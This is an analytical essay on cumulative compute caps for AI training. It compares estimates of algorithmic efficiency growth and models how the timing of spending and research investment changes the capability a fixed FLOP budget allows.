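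Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, which would exaggerate progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by comparing models' scores on tests for which a leading lab has published results with their scores on other tests. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also small compared with normal frontier progress of about 0.55 units a year. Tuning therefore probably explains little of the measured progress, though this comparison would miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups.

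Some figures close to the 3× estimate for training compute measure the cost of running a trained model, which is not part of a training budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of test performance falls 5× to 10× a year, of which about 3× comes from better algorithms. This does not confirm the training estimate, because the two kinds of efficiency need not rise together. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more compute on training it.

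### Better algorithms or better data

At 10× a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out in the Epoch AI post that this is hard to believe because the two models are too similar in design. Ho's explanation is that some algorithms help more in larger training runs and that much of the progress comes from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate training data with other models and spend billions of dollars on data.

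*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates how fast the required compute falls when the data stay the same. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, in which each record comes with its code. Combined with earlier records for models like GPT-2, the results imply that the FLOP required fell by 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the estimate to 2.2× a year.

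Data quality may not account for most of that allowance. GPT-2's developers seem to have trained it many times over on the same text, which wastes compute. Gundlach estimates that better data alone reduced the compute needed for general language ability by a factor of 2 to 4 over the whole period, but thinks data may matter more for specialised tests such as advanced maths. The competition is also limited as evidence, because contestants optimise for one small model and some of their tricks don't work on larger ones.

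Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical about algorithms. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This excludes the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the correct choice of settings for it. On this view, the 2024 estimate mostly reflects a few old ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. Byrnes also suspects that estimates from inside AI companies count some improvements twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as algorithmic progress even though it only restored the previous efficiency.

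Byrnes checks this view against nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly splits this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from software that makes better use of it, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two raise A, by a combined 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year, which is close to Gundlach's range.

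Commenters on the essay challenged this. One listed 15 recent techniques that Byrnes's main source had not tested, which led Byrnes to raise the estimate for algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 model, used about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same score on a language test. Byrnes answered that Gopher's developers had far more books to train on, so data could explain the gap. In another reply, a commenter argued that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one without it. Byrnes agrees that such training matters a great deal but treats it as separate from the learning algorithm.

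Much of this dispute is over how to label the gains, which matters little for a compute budget because better algorithms, data and post-training all raise A. The low figure of 30 percent a year leaves out two of these sources, so it is too low for A as a whole. The source would matter more to a regulator trying to slow A down, because restricting research on algorithms would do little to slow improvements in data.

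The rate also varies with the capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best few percent of models achieve for a given amount of pre-training compute. Between 2024 and early 2025, this score stayed nearly the same from one period to the next on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, but kept rising on maths. The stability is only weak evidence against fast progress, because most of the periods were three months long. Even at 3× a year, the compute needed would fall by only about a quarter in three months. But the contrast with maths suggests that a single value of A leaves out real differences between skills.

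### Catching up and moving the frontier

The line fits all measure how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. MIRI calls this catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that no model has yet reached. Nobody can observe it directly, because someone would have to build today's best model with the methods of several years ago and see how much compute it took.

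The compute needed for a given capability probably falls faster for developers who are catching up. They know that the capability is achievable, may know roughly how others achieved it, and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that this last method reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but does not help a developer exceed them with the same compute.

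Mertens and colleagues find that, below the frontier, the compute required for a modest score fell by a factor of 50 or more. At the frontier, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of about 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, enough on its own to explain the entire improvement in scores. This result probably understates efficiency gains at the frontier. GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models, its training compute is an outside estimate, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models.

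*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes more of the progress to better methods. It estimates that the best models would still gain about 0.3 capability units a year if training compute stopped growing, more than half of the actual rate of 0.55. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if frontier progress came only from more training compute.

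Under a cumulative cap, the highest capability anyone can reach depends on frontier progress, while catch-up progress determines how small a share of the budget others need to match it. Using MIRI's 16× or 60× to calculate the highest capability would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of waiting. The 3.5× of Whitfill and colleagues and the 6× from the main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are better suited, because both follow models that were among the most capable of their time. Even these assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a training run of any size, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects. Their intervals are also wide, running from almost no progress to about 50× a year.

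## If efficiency rises with time alone, how much does delay raise the limit?

If the efficiency multiplier, A, triples every year whatever anyone spends, a compute budget saved for three years is worth 27 times as much as the same budget spent today. If A grows tenfold a year, it is worth 1,000 times as much. Both figures come from the simplest model of progress:

A(t) = g^t,

where g is the factor by which A grows each year and t is the number of years since the budget began.

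Researchers already use this assumption for other purposes. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a small developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 and assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year, regardless of spending. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, many forecasts likewise assume smooth gains at every level of compute. Nobody seems to have applied the assumption to a cumulative FLOP budget, so the schedules below go beyond both papers.

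### One run, today or in three years

Suppose the whole budget, B, is 10^26 FLOP. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists, at about 5 × 10^26. Spending the whole budget on one run today gives 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The same run in three years gives 2.7 × 10^27 if g is 3, and 10^29 if g is 10. At 3.5× and 6× a year, the two estimates best suited to the frontier, the three-year delay multiplies effective compute by 43 and 216.

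Capability rises less steeply than effective compute. Under the power law of Whitfill and colleagues, which has an exponent of 0.454, 27 times the effective compute makes the time horizon 4.5 times as long, and 1,000 times makes it 23 times as long. If a model trained today could complete half of ten-hour tasks, the delayed model could complete half of 45-hour tasks in the first case and half of 230-hour tasks in the second.

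At g = 3, a developer that holds back 4 percent of its budget for three years can then achieve as much with that share as the entire budget would have achieved at the start. The highest capability any developer reaches therefore depends heavily on how long the most patient one waits, even if everyone else spends early.

### Schedules over five years

On the total-spending reading, where every operation counts, developers who spend the budget evenly over T years get effective compute of

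∫₀ᵀ (B/T) g^t dt = B(g^T − 1) / (T ln g).

With T = 5 and g = 3, this is 242B/5.49, or about 44B. The table compares this figure with those for other schedules, including one in which compute use grows fivefold a year, roughly as training compute for leading models does now.

| Schedule over five years | Effective compute, g = 3 | Effective compute, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | B | B |
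| Even spending | 44B | 8,700B |
| Spending grows 5× a year | 144B | 41,000B |
| All at the end | 243B | 100,000B |

If spending is even and g = 3, the last year supplies two-thirds of the effective compute and the first year less than 1 percent. Further delay helps a developer less if its spending already falls mostly at the end because it is growing.

The choice of schedule changes effective compute by a factor of 243 even at the slower rate of progress, whereas it changes warming from carbon by a few percent in most experiments. The power law for time horizons reduces the factor of 243 to 12, which is still too large to ignore.

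*GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), adds up training compute in the same way. In the model, the largest training run grows each period by the effective compute used for training in that period, so earlier compute keeps its value. However, efficiency in the model depends on research spending rather than rising with time alone.

### End dates and ceilings

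If A grows forever and the budget has no end date, the cap does not limit capability at all. A developer who wants effective compute X only has to wait

t = ln(X/B) / ln g

years before spending the budget. For instance, the default estimate in *GATE* of the effective compute needed to train AI that can automate every task is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Ignoring progress since early 2025, the reference date for those figures, a budget of 10^26 FLOP would reach the default after 22 years at g = 3 and after 10.5 years at g = 10.

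*The Closing Window* reaches a similar conclusion about compute limits in general. If algorithmic progress does not slow, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

An end date makes the limit finite, at B × g^T. But for a budget that runs from now to the end of 2040, the limit is about 5 million times B at g = 3 and 100 trillion times B at g = 10. The budget also doesn't limit what developers train after the end date.

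Efficiency, A, presumably cannot grow forever, because learning anything must take some minimum amount of computation. If A can never exceed A_max, the budget B can never yield more than B × A_max, on either reading of capability. A developer would reach that limit by waiting until A stopped rising and then using the whole budget in one run. Waiting longer would bring no further benefit.

Estimates of A_max are little more than guesses. Erdil and colleagues call theirs "highly speculative". Their table of parameters gives a default of 10^4 relative to the methods of early 2025, their text gives 10^5, and their range runs from 50 to 10^8. They draw on several rough arguments:

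- **Image recognition.** A theoretical minimum for the size of a model suggests that developers could have trained a leading image classifier with about ten orders of magnitude less compute.
- **The human brain.** A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. That is twelve orders of magnitude below one median estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI.
- **Past progress.** Algorithms have gained about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Erdil and colleagues think another four are more likely than not.

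The default of 10^4 matches past progress. Past progress is a reason to expect further gains, but it isn't evidence of where they would stop. The bottom of the range looks too low, because at 10× a year, methods would have become 50 times as efficient in less than two years.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note by its own description, estimates that training efficiency could still improve by about twelve orders of magnitude. It assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. It adds four to ten orders of magnitude because AI could have better data than people learn from and better algorithms than the brain's. The GPT-6 figure now looks high, since David Sacks put the leading models of 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, the same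 reasoning would leave seven to thirteen orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, and places the upper bound far beyond the brain. Its estimate adds little independent support because it relies on the same comparison with human learning.

There are some reasons to expect a lower ceiling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the 2022 correction of a mistaken scaling rule, one of the past gains that developers cannot repeat. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a self-reinforcing burst of software progress would last for more than one order of magnitude. But slower progress could continue after such a burst, so one order of magnitude is not an estimate of A_max. Redwood Research's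 *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says that catch-up progress probably has a lower absolute limit than frontier progress. A ceiling estimated from catch-up progress could therefore be too low for a budget meant to limit the best models.

This uncertainty makes it very hard to choose the budget, B. Suppose a regulator wants to keep effective compute below 10^30 FLOP permanently. If A_max is 10^4, B can be 10^26 FLOP for the whole world. If A_max is 10^12, B has to be 10^18 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in under an hour.

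### Comparing the growth rates

Seshadri's condition for carbon budgets shows why timing matters so much more for compute. Warming is path-independent when cumulative emissions grow much faster, in percentage terms, than the airborne fraction changes. Seshadri notes that this follows from the difference in timescales and not from any particular physics, which makes it reasonable to try the test on compute. Cumulative compute, M, then takes the place of cumulative emissions, and A takes the place of the airborne fraction. The ratio of timescales is

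τ_M / τ_A = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of M),

where both rates are logarithmic. The ratio has to be far below 1, and for CO2 it is about 0.05.

In 2025 Redwood Research quoted an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for leading models was growing 4.5× a year. If cumulative compute grows at that rate and A triples each year, the ratio is ln 3/ln 4.5, or 0.73. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at 5× a year, which lowers the ratio only slightly, to 0.68. At that ratio, better methods supply about 40 percent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. If A grows tenfold a year, with compute still growing 5× a year, the ratio is 1.4 and better methods contribute more than the extra compute does.

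The rate of 5× a year describes the largest models, and the world's cumulative training compute may grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If cumulative training compute also tripled each year, the ratio at g = 3 would be exactly 1.

The leading labs cannot outgrow the rest of the industry for long either. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with a fifth of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so within five years they use about 80 percent of the total. After that, their growth depends on the supply of chips. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, and at that rate the ratio would be 1.2 for g = 3.

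A binding cap makes the ratio worse because it slows the growth of M but, in this model, doesn't affect A. If developers stretch out the last of a budget and add only 10 percent a year to cumulative compute, the ratio is about 11 at g = 3. The condition for CO2 fails in the same way when emissions approach zero.

Timing could still matter little if a compute budget covered a period short enough for methods to change little. Seshadri gives a similar example from climate, HFC-143a, an industrial gas that lasts about 52 years in the air. If its emissions fall nearly to zero by the middle of the century, warming depends mainly on the total emitted while emissions continue, but this does not hold if they fall slowly. For compute, at g = 3, A rises by about 10 percent in a month, so a monthly budget would be nearly path-independent. But that would be a calendar-based limit, and a regulator would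 have to set a new one every month.

### When to start a long computation

Scientists faced a similar question long before anyone proposed limits on AI training. Computers keep getting faster for the same price, so a very long calculation may finish sooner if it starts later on a better machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates how long to wait before starting.

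They assume that a fixed sum of money buys one computer, and that the computing power available for that sum doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, someone who waits s months before buying will finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. This total is smallest when s = 26 × ln(N/26), where 26 months is the time computing power takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the calculation takes less than 26 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so it is best to start immediately. For a calculation of 41 months, the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves about three months overall. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The same warning applies to g^t.

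Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fix a deadline instead of the amount of work. A developer can start early and train for longer, or start late with better hardware. If the FLOP per second that a dollar buys grows at a logarithmic rate r, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D performs a total proportional to

e^(rS) × (D − S).

Effective compute is greatest when a run with a fixed end date lasts 1/r years, where r is the continuous annual growth rate of efficiency. With Epoch AI's estimate of hardware progress alone, r is 0.281 and the best length is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms raise r and shorten the best length. In a later update, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at 3× a year and got a best length of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. At 10× a year, the same formula gives less than five months.

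In both models, a month's delay loses a month of machine time, because a purchased computer does useful work only while it runs. A FLOP budget removes this loss, since unspent FLOP remain available. The closest match to such a budget is renting hardware, where Sevilla and colleagues see a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* points out that if developers could rent unlimited hardware, the model would imply waiting until the last possible moment.

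In practice a run cannot be instantaneous, partly because training does not divide perfectly among chips, but a developer could still spend a budget of 10^26 FLOP quite late. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so at full speed they would use the budget in about 16 hours. Even a run that took the last six months of a five-year period, using its first-day methods throughout, would get 140B at g = 3 instead of 243B.

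Cheaper hardware is central to the older models, but it does not increase the value of a FLOP budget. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed sum of money would buy 7.3 times as many FLOP after five years. If g = 3 as well, the five-year wait would multiply the value of a dollar budget by about 1,800 and that of a FLOP budget by 243. Falling prices still give a developer under a FLOP cap another reason to wait, because the same run would cost about 70 percent less after three years.

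### Why a developer might spend early

The largest figures assume that a developer is willing to wait years before training anything, and there is little sign that developers plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* looked at 95 past training runs and found that the average run used a chip design 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, said they could not plan around progress in hardware and software because it was too hard to predict. In a comment on the analysis, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement from longer training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

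But none of those developers had a fixed lifetime supply of FLOP. They could train a model now and a better one next year, so they gave up little by training early. Under a cumulative cap they would have to choose between the two, so their past behavior is weak evidence of what they would do.

Only a very impatient developer would spend now rather than wait. At g = 3, each year of waiting lengthens the time horizon by about 65 percent. If a developer values a model in proportion to its time horizon, they would spend now only if a year's delay reduced the value of a given model by about 40 percent or more.

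For a company that depends on sales, a loss of that size is plausible. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and this revenue helps pay for more compute. A company that held back its models during such a quarter would lose customers and funding. A government, or a company with other sources of income, could wait longer.

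Competition further limits how long a developer can wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rival as a deadline, so that no capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months are an assumption, but they show how competition reduces the gain from delay. A developer who can wait only one year gains a factor of 3 or 10, rather than the 243 or 100,000 possible with a longer wait. In Gan's model, delay also costs more when the compute used for research could serve customers as soon as the research is finished.

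Developers' willingness to delay would also depend on how a regulator divides the budget. If all developers draw on one shared total, competitors may use any compute that one of them saves, so each has a reason to spend quickly. A developer with its own fixed share can save compute without that risk. Fixed shares would make the cap easier to administer, but they would also encourage delay, which raises the level of capability that developers can reach under the cap.

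If every developer waited, nobody would run the experiments that lead to better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, A would grow more slowly than g^t under a tight cap, and waiting would raise the limit by less than these calculations imply.

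## What if efficiency gains come from spending compute?

If better methods come only from experiments that draw on the budget, the 27-fold gain from saving a budget for three years disappears, because methods stop improving when everyone stops spending. Whether the budget then sets the same limit no matter when it is spent depends mostly on whether slow research gets more out of each FLOP than fast research.

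### A model of where better methods come from

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the efficiency multiplier, A, follows a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × e^λ,

where e is the experimental compute used per year and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to doing more research at once. If λ is 1, doubling e doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling e raises the speed by only about 40 percent. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given amount of research always adds the same amount to A, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as A grows.

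Whitfill and colleagues use this model for forecasting and do not apply it to a fixed budget, so the calculations below go beyond their paper. Rearranging the equation and adding up over T years gives

A(T)^β = A(0)^β + βk ∫₀ᵀ e(t)^λ dt.

If λ = 1, the integral is total experimental compute, E. Final efficiency then depends on how much compute researchers used for experiments, not on how quickly they used it.

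The order of spending still matters, because experiments only help training runs that come after them. A developer who trains its largest model first and experiments afterwards gets a worse model. Capability therefore depends on the schedule even with λ = 1, so strict path independence does not hold. But the budget fixes the highest capability that any schedule can reach, and delay does not raise it. This is enough for a regulator who wants to cap capability.

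### Fast and slow research

If λ is below 1, the same compute produces more progress when it is spent slowly. Suppose λ = 0.5 and researchers have 100 units of experimental compute. Using all of it in one year produces √100, or 10, units of progress. Using 10 units a year for ten years produces 10 × √10, or about 32. With β = 1, the slower schedule adds about 3.2 times as much to A.

There are good reasons to expect λ to be below 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, make the same point about hardware, noting that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only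 allows more experiments in each round. Neither work measures λ.

The table gives the formula's results for several values. It compares spreading experimental compute evenly over some period with spreading the same amount over a period ten times as long. The figures exclude progress made before the budget began, so they are upper limits.

| Assumptions | Growth in A per year if research inputs triple each year | Gain in A from taking ten times as long |
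|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 3× | None |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1 | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 3× | 10× |
| λ = 1, β = 1.05, with a constant number of researchers providing two-thirds of research input | 2.8×, if staff also triple | 4.3× |

When research compute grows exponentially, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of compute, so the historical trend can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β. The effect of the pace of research, however, depends on λ itself. As a result, λ = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 give the same growth rate but have opposite implications for a budget.

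### Researchers' time is not in the budget

The last row of the table comes from a version of the model in an appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, which adds human researchers:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × (e^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

Here L is the amount of research labor and α is its weight relative to compute. The cited estimates for OpenAI are about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β.

A compute cap does not limit how long people can think. If a developer spreads the same experiments over more years, its researchers put in more years of work, and A rises further. With a constant staff, the exponent on compute is λ(1 − α), so the pace drops out only if

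λ(1 − α) = 1.

At α = 0.67, λ would have to be about 3, so doubling both staff and compute would make research about eight times as fast. That seems very unlikely given how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is at most 1, the condition holds only when λ is exactly 1 and labor contributes nothing.

Whitfill and colleagues find that including labor in their model makes little difference to their forecasts. Halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent with labor included and 50 percent without it. But this result reflects a period when OpenAI's compute grew far faster than its staff, which grew about 1.6× a year. Under a tight cap, compute would stop growing while researchers kept working, and their contribution would matter much more.

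### Dividing a budget between experiments and training

A developer under a cumulative cap has to decide how much of the budget to use for finding better methods and how much for the final training run. Let r = λ/β. For a fixed period, and if the new research is large compared with everything done before, A is proportional to E^r. Effective compute in the final run is then proportional to

E^r × (B − E).

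This is greatest when

E = rB / (1 + r),

which leaves B/(1 + r) for training. At r = 0.95, the developer should spend 49 percent of the budget on experiments. Substituting this back in shows that the highest effective compute is proportional to B^(1+r).

A cap therefore reduces effective compute more if efficiency gains depend on spending compute. Halving the budget halves effective compute when A rises with time alone. When A depends on compute, the same cut divides effective compute by 2^1.95, or about 3.9, because the developer has half as much compute for both the training run and the research behind it. Under the power law for time horizons, the horizon becomes 46 percent shorter instead of 27 percent.

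The formula fails for small budgets, because a developer already has the methods that earlier research produced. Take λ = β = 1, and let E₀ be the experimental compute that produced today's methods. Effective compute is then proportional to (E₀ + E)(B − E), and the best amount to spend on experiments is (B − E₀)/2. If B is ten times E₀, experiments should take 45 percent of the budget, which roughly triples the effective compute of the final run. If B is smaller than E₀, the developer should put the whole budget into training.

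This case could arise under a strict cap. If experimental compute has been tripling each year, all past spending equals only about 11 months at the current rate. When the budget is smaller than that, halving it only halves effective compute.

Developers currently spend much more compute on experiments than is optimal under the formula. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. That split would be optimal only if r were 9. Including a constant number of researchers in the formula widens the gap, because it lowers the exponent on compute to about 0.31 and the optimal share for experiments to 24 percent.

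The 90 percent share may be so high partly because it includes all training that did not directly shape a released model, not just the search for efficiency. Another possible reason is that developers expect to train many more models, and a better method helps all of them, while a final run produces only one. A developer with a fixed lifetime budget would have fewer later models to improve, so it might shift compute from experiments to training.

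### Does compute really drive progress?

Whitfill and colleagues support their model with the comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models described earlier. Across 30 data points, a single slope between training compute and time horizon explains 91 percent of the variation left after accounting for differences between model families and tests (R² = 0.906). This rises to 95 percent after correcting for models trained on too little or too much data for their size.

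The close fit supports the power law but provides almost no evidence about whether experiments raise A, because A stays nearly fixed within a model family. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments raise A, and note that other models could fit the same data.

If efficiency gains come from spending compute, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress considerably. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In one forecast based on these projections, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. The delays would be longer if extra effective compute brings diminishing returns, as the levelling off among the largest models hints. In that case, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

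The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes both labor and compute. With Kokotajlo's parameters, AI fully automates coding in 2030. This is delayed to 2039 if experimental and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, and to early 2031 if they stop growing at the start of 2029. Both scenarios hold annual compute constant and do not cap the total, so neither tests a cumulative budget. They do show that the effect of a freeze builds up gradually, because research continues at the level it had reached and loses only the growth that would have followed.

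The same model assumes, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as fast. This means an exponent of 0.4 on compute, whereas pace would not matter if the exponent were 1. Spreading the same experimental compute over ten times as long would then produce about four times as much research progress in total. The 2.5 figure is a judgment, though one made by people who follow the field closely.

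The best evidence against a strong role for compute in efficiency gains comes from individual discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the experiments in the original paper. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A budget of 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 2.5 million projects of that size.

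Barnett then found that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion is probably too strong for a cumulative budget. Barnett's test compares each innovation with the cap separately, but a cumulative budget has to cover all of them together. The estimates also leave out the compute used for failed experiments, for earlier work that an innovation built on, and for later work to check that it still helped in large models. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, but these are mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, which save time or memory but do little to reduce the FLOP counted against a budget.

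Discoveries may also be starting to require more compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount, compute use grew 2.53× a year (95% interval: 1.86× to 3.38×). If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a budget of 10^26 FLOP would cover only a hundred such projects. But researchers with more hardware tended to use more compute, so part of the growth may reflect what was available rather than what was needed. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

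OpenAI's spending is some evidence that experiments are worth a lot of compute. A company would be unlikely to put 90 percent of its research compute into work it could do on eight chips, although some of that compute may have had other purposes. A tight cap would probably slow the growth of A without stopping it.

Even if A depends entirely on research, an individual developer can gain from waiting while others experiment. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. A developer with its own fixed share of a budget could therefore read other developers' papers and train later with better methods.

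### Telling time from compute

The historical record may not show whether A grows with time or with spending. Economists have faced the same problem with other technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of airplanes, cost falls as a power of the number of units ever produced. Moore's law resembles the time-driven account of A, and Wright's law resembles the account in which total spending determines A.

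Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the early years and used it to predict the later ones. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The reason is that production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then t = ln(x)/g, and cost falls as

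x^(−m/g).

This relationship has the form of Wright's law, even if time alone caused the improvement. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that included both time and production, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. This shows how hard it is to estimate the two effects together.

The problem is worse for AI because research labor has also grown exponentially. In the rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year. Time, labor or compute alone could therefore account for the whole efficiency trend.

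The ratio of growth rates used earlier to test path independence has the same ambiguity. It was about 0.7 to 1 for A growing 3× a year. If time drives A, a ratio that high means a budget loosens quickly with delay. If research compute drives A, the same ratio is an estimate of r, and a high value means a cap is especially strict.

Large swings in spending would help separate the explanations. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that Wright's law can outperform Moore's law only when the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot. That growth rarely fluctuates much, because adding up many years of production smooths out the swings. A sudden freeze on experimental compute would be informative, but nobody has tried one.

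Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute. This would be expensive, but using AI agents instead of human researchers would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. To estimate λ for a budget, researchers would also need to compare the results of using the same amount of compute quickly and slowly. Epoch AI says, in a summary of a 2025 newsletter on the related debate about AI improving itself, that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize.

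### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and that work uses compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

The result depends on whether this compute counts toward the budget. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If the budget covers both running them and their experiments, both research inputs come out of B, and the condition under which pace doesn't matter returns from λ(1 − α) = 1 to λ = 1. If the budget covers only training and experiments, developers can add as much AI labor as they can afford without using any of the budget, and they will get larger efficiency gains from the same experiments.

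Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much AI systems can achieve with a fixed amount of experimental compute. In their eight tasks, which include choosing training data and training small language models, an AI model designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, runs the experiments on a single H100 chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four experienced human researchers also took part, and the AI results are compared with the best human attempt on each task.

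To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the trend carried over to research at the largest AI companies, each unit of experimental compute would do 16 times as much work after a year. Delay would become valuable again, even with λ = 1, because researchers would learn more from experiments they held back for a year. But AI systems become better research assistants only if someone spends compute on training better ones. A developer under a global cap might do best to spend part of the budget early on a model that is good at research, and then use it to plan the remaining experiments.

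The trend may not carry over to other work, because these tasks have quick, reliable scoring and need only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. The quality of the final results also improved more slowly than efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

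More thinking can partly replace experiments. A version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning between experiments used compute about 1.38 times as efficiently, but its total cost was 53 percent higher. The interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. If thinking does save experiments, a budget that leaves out the compute used for thinking will be looser than it appears.

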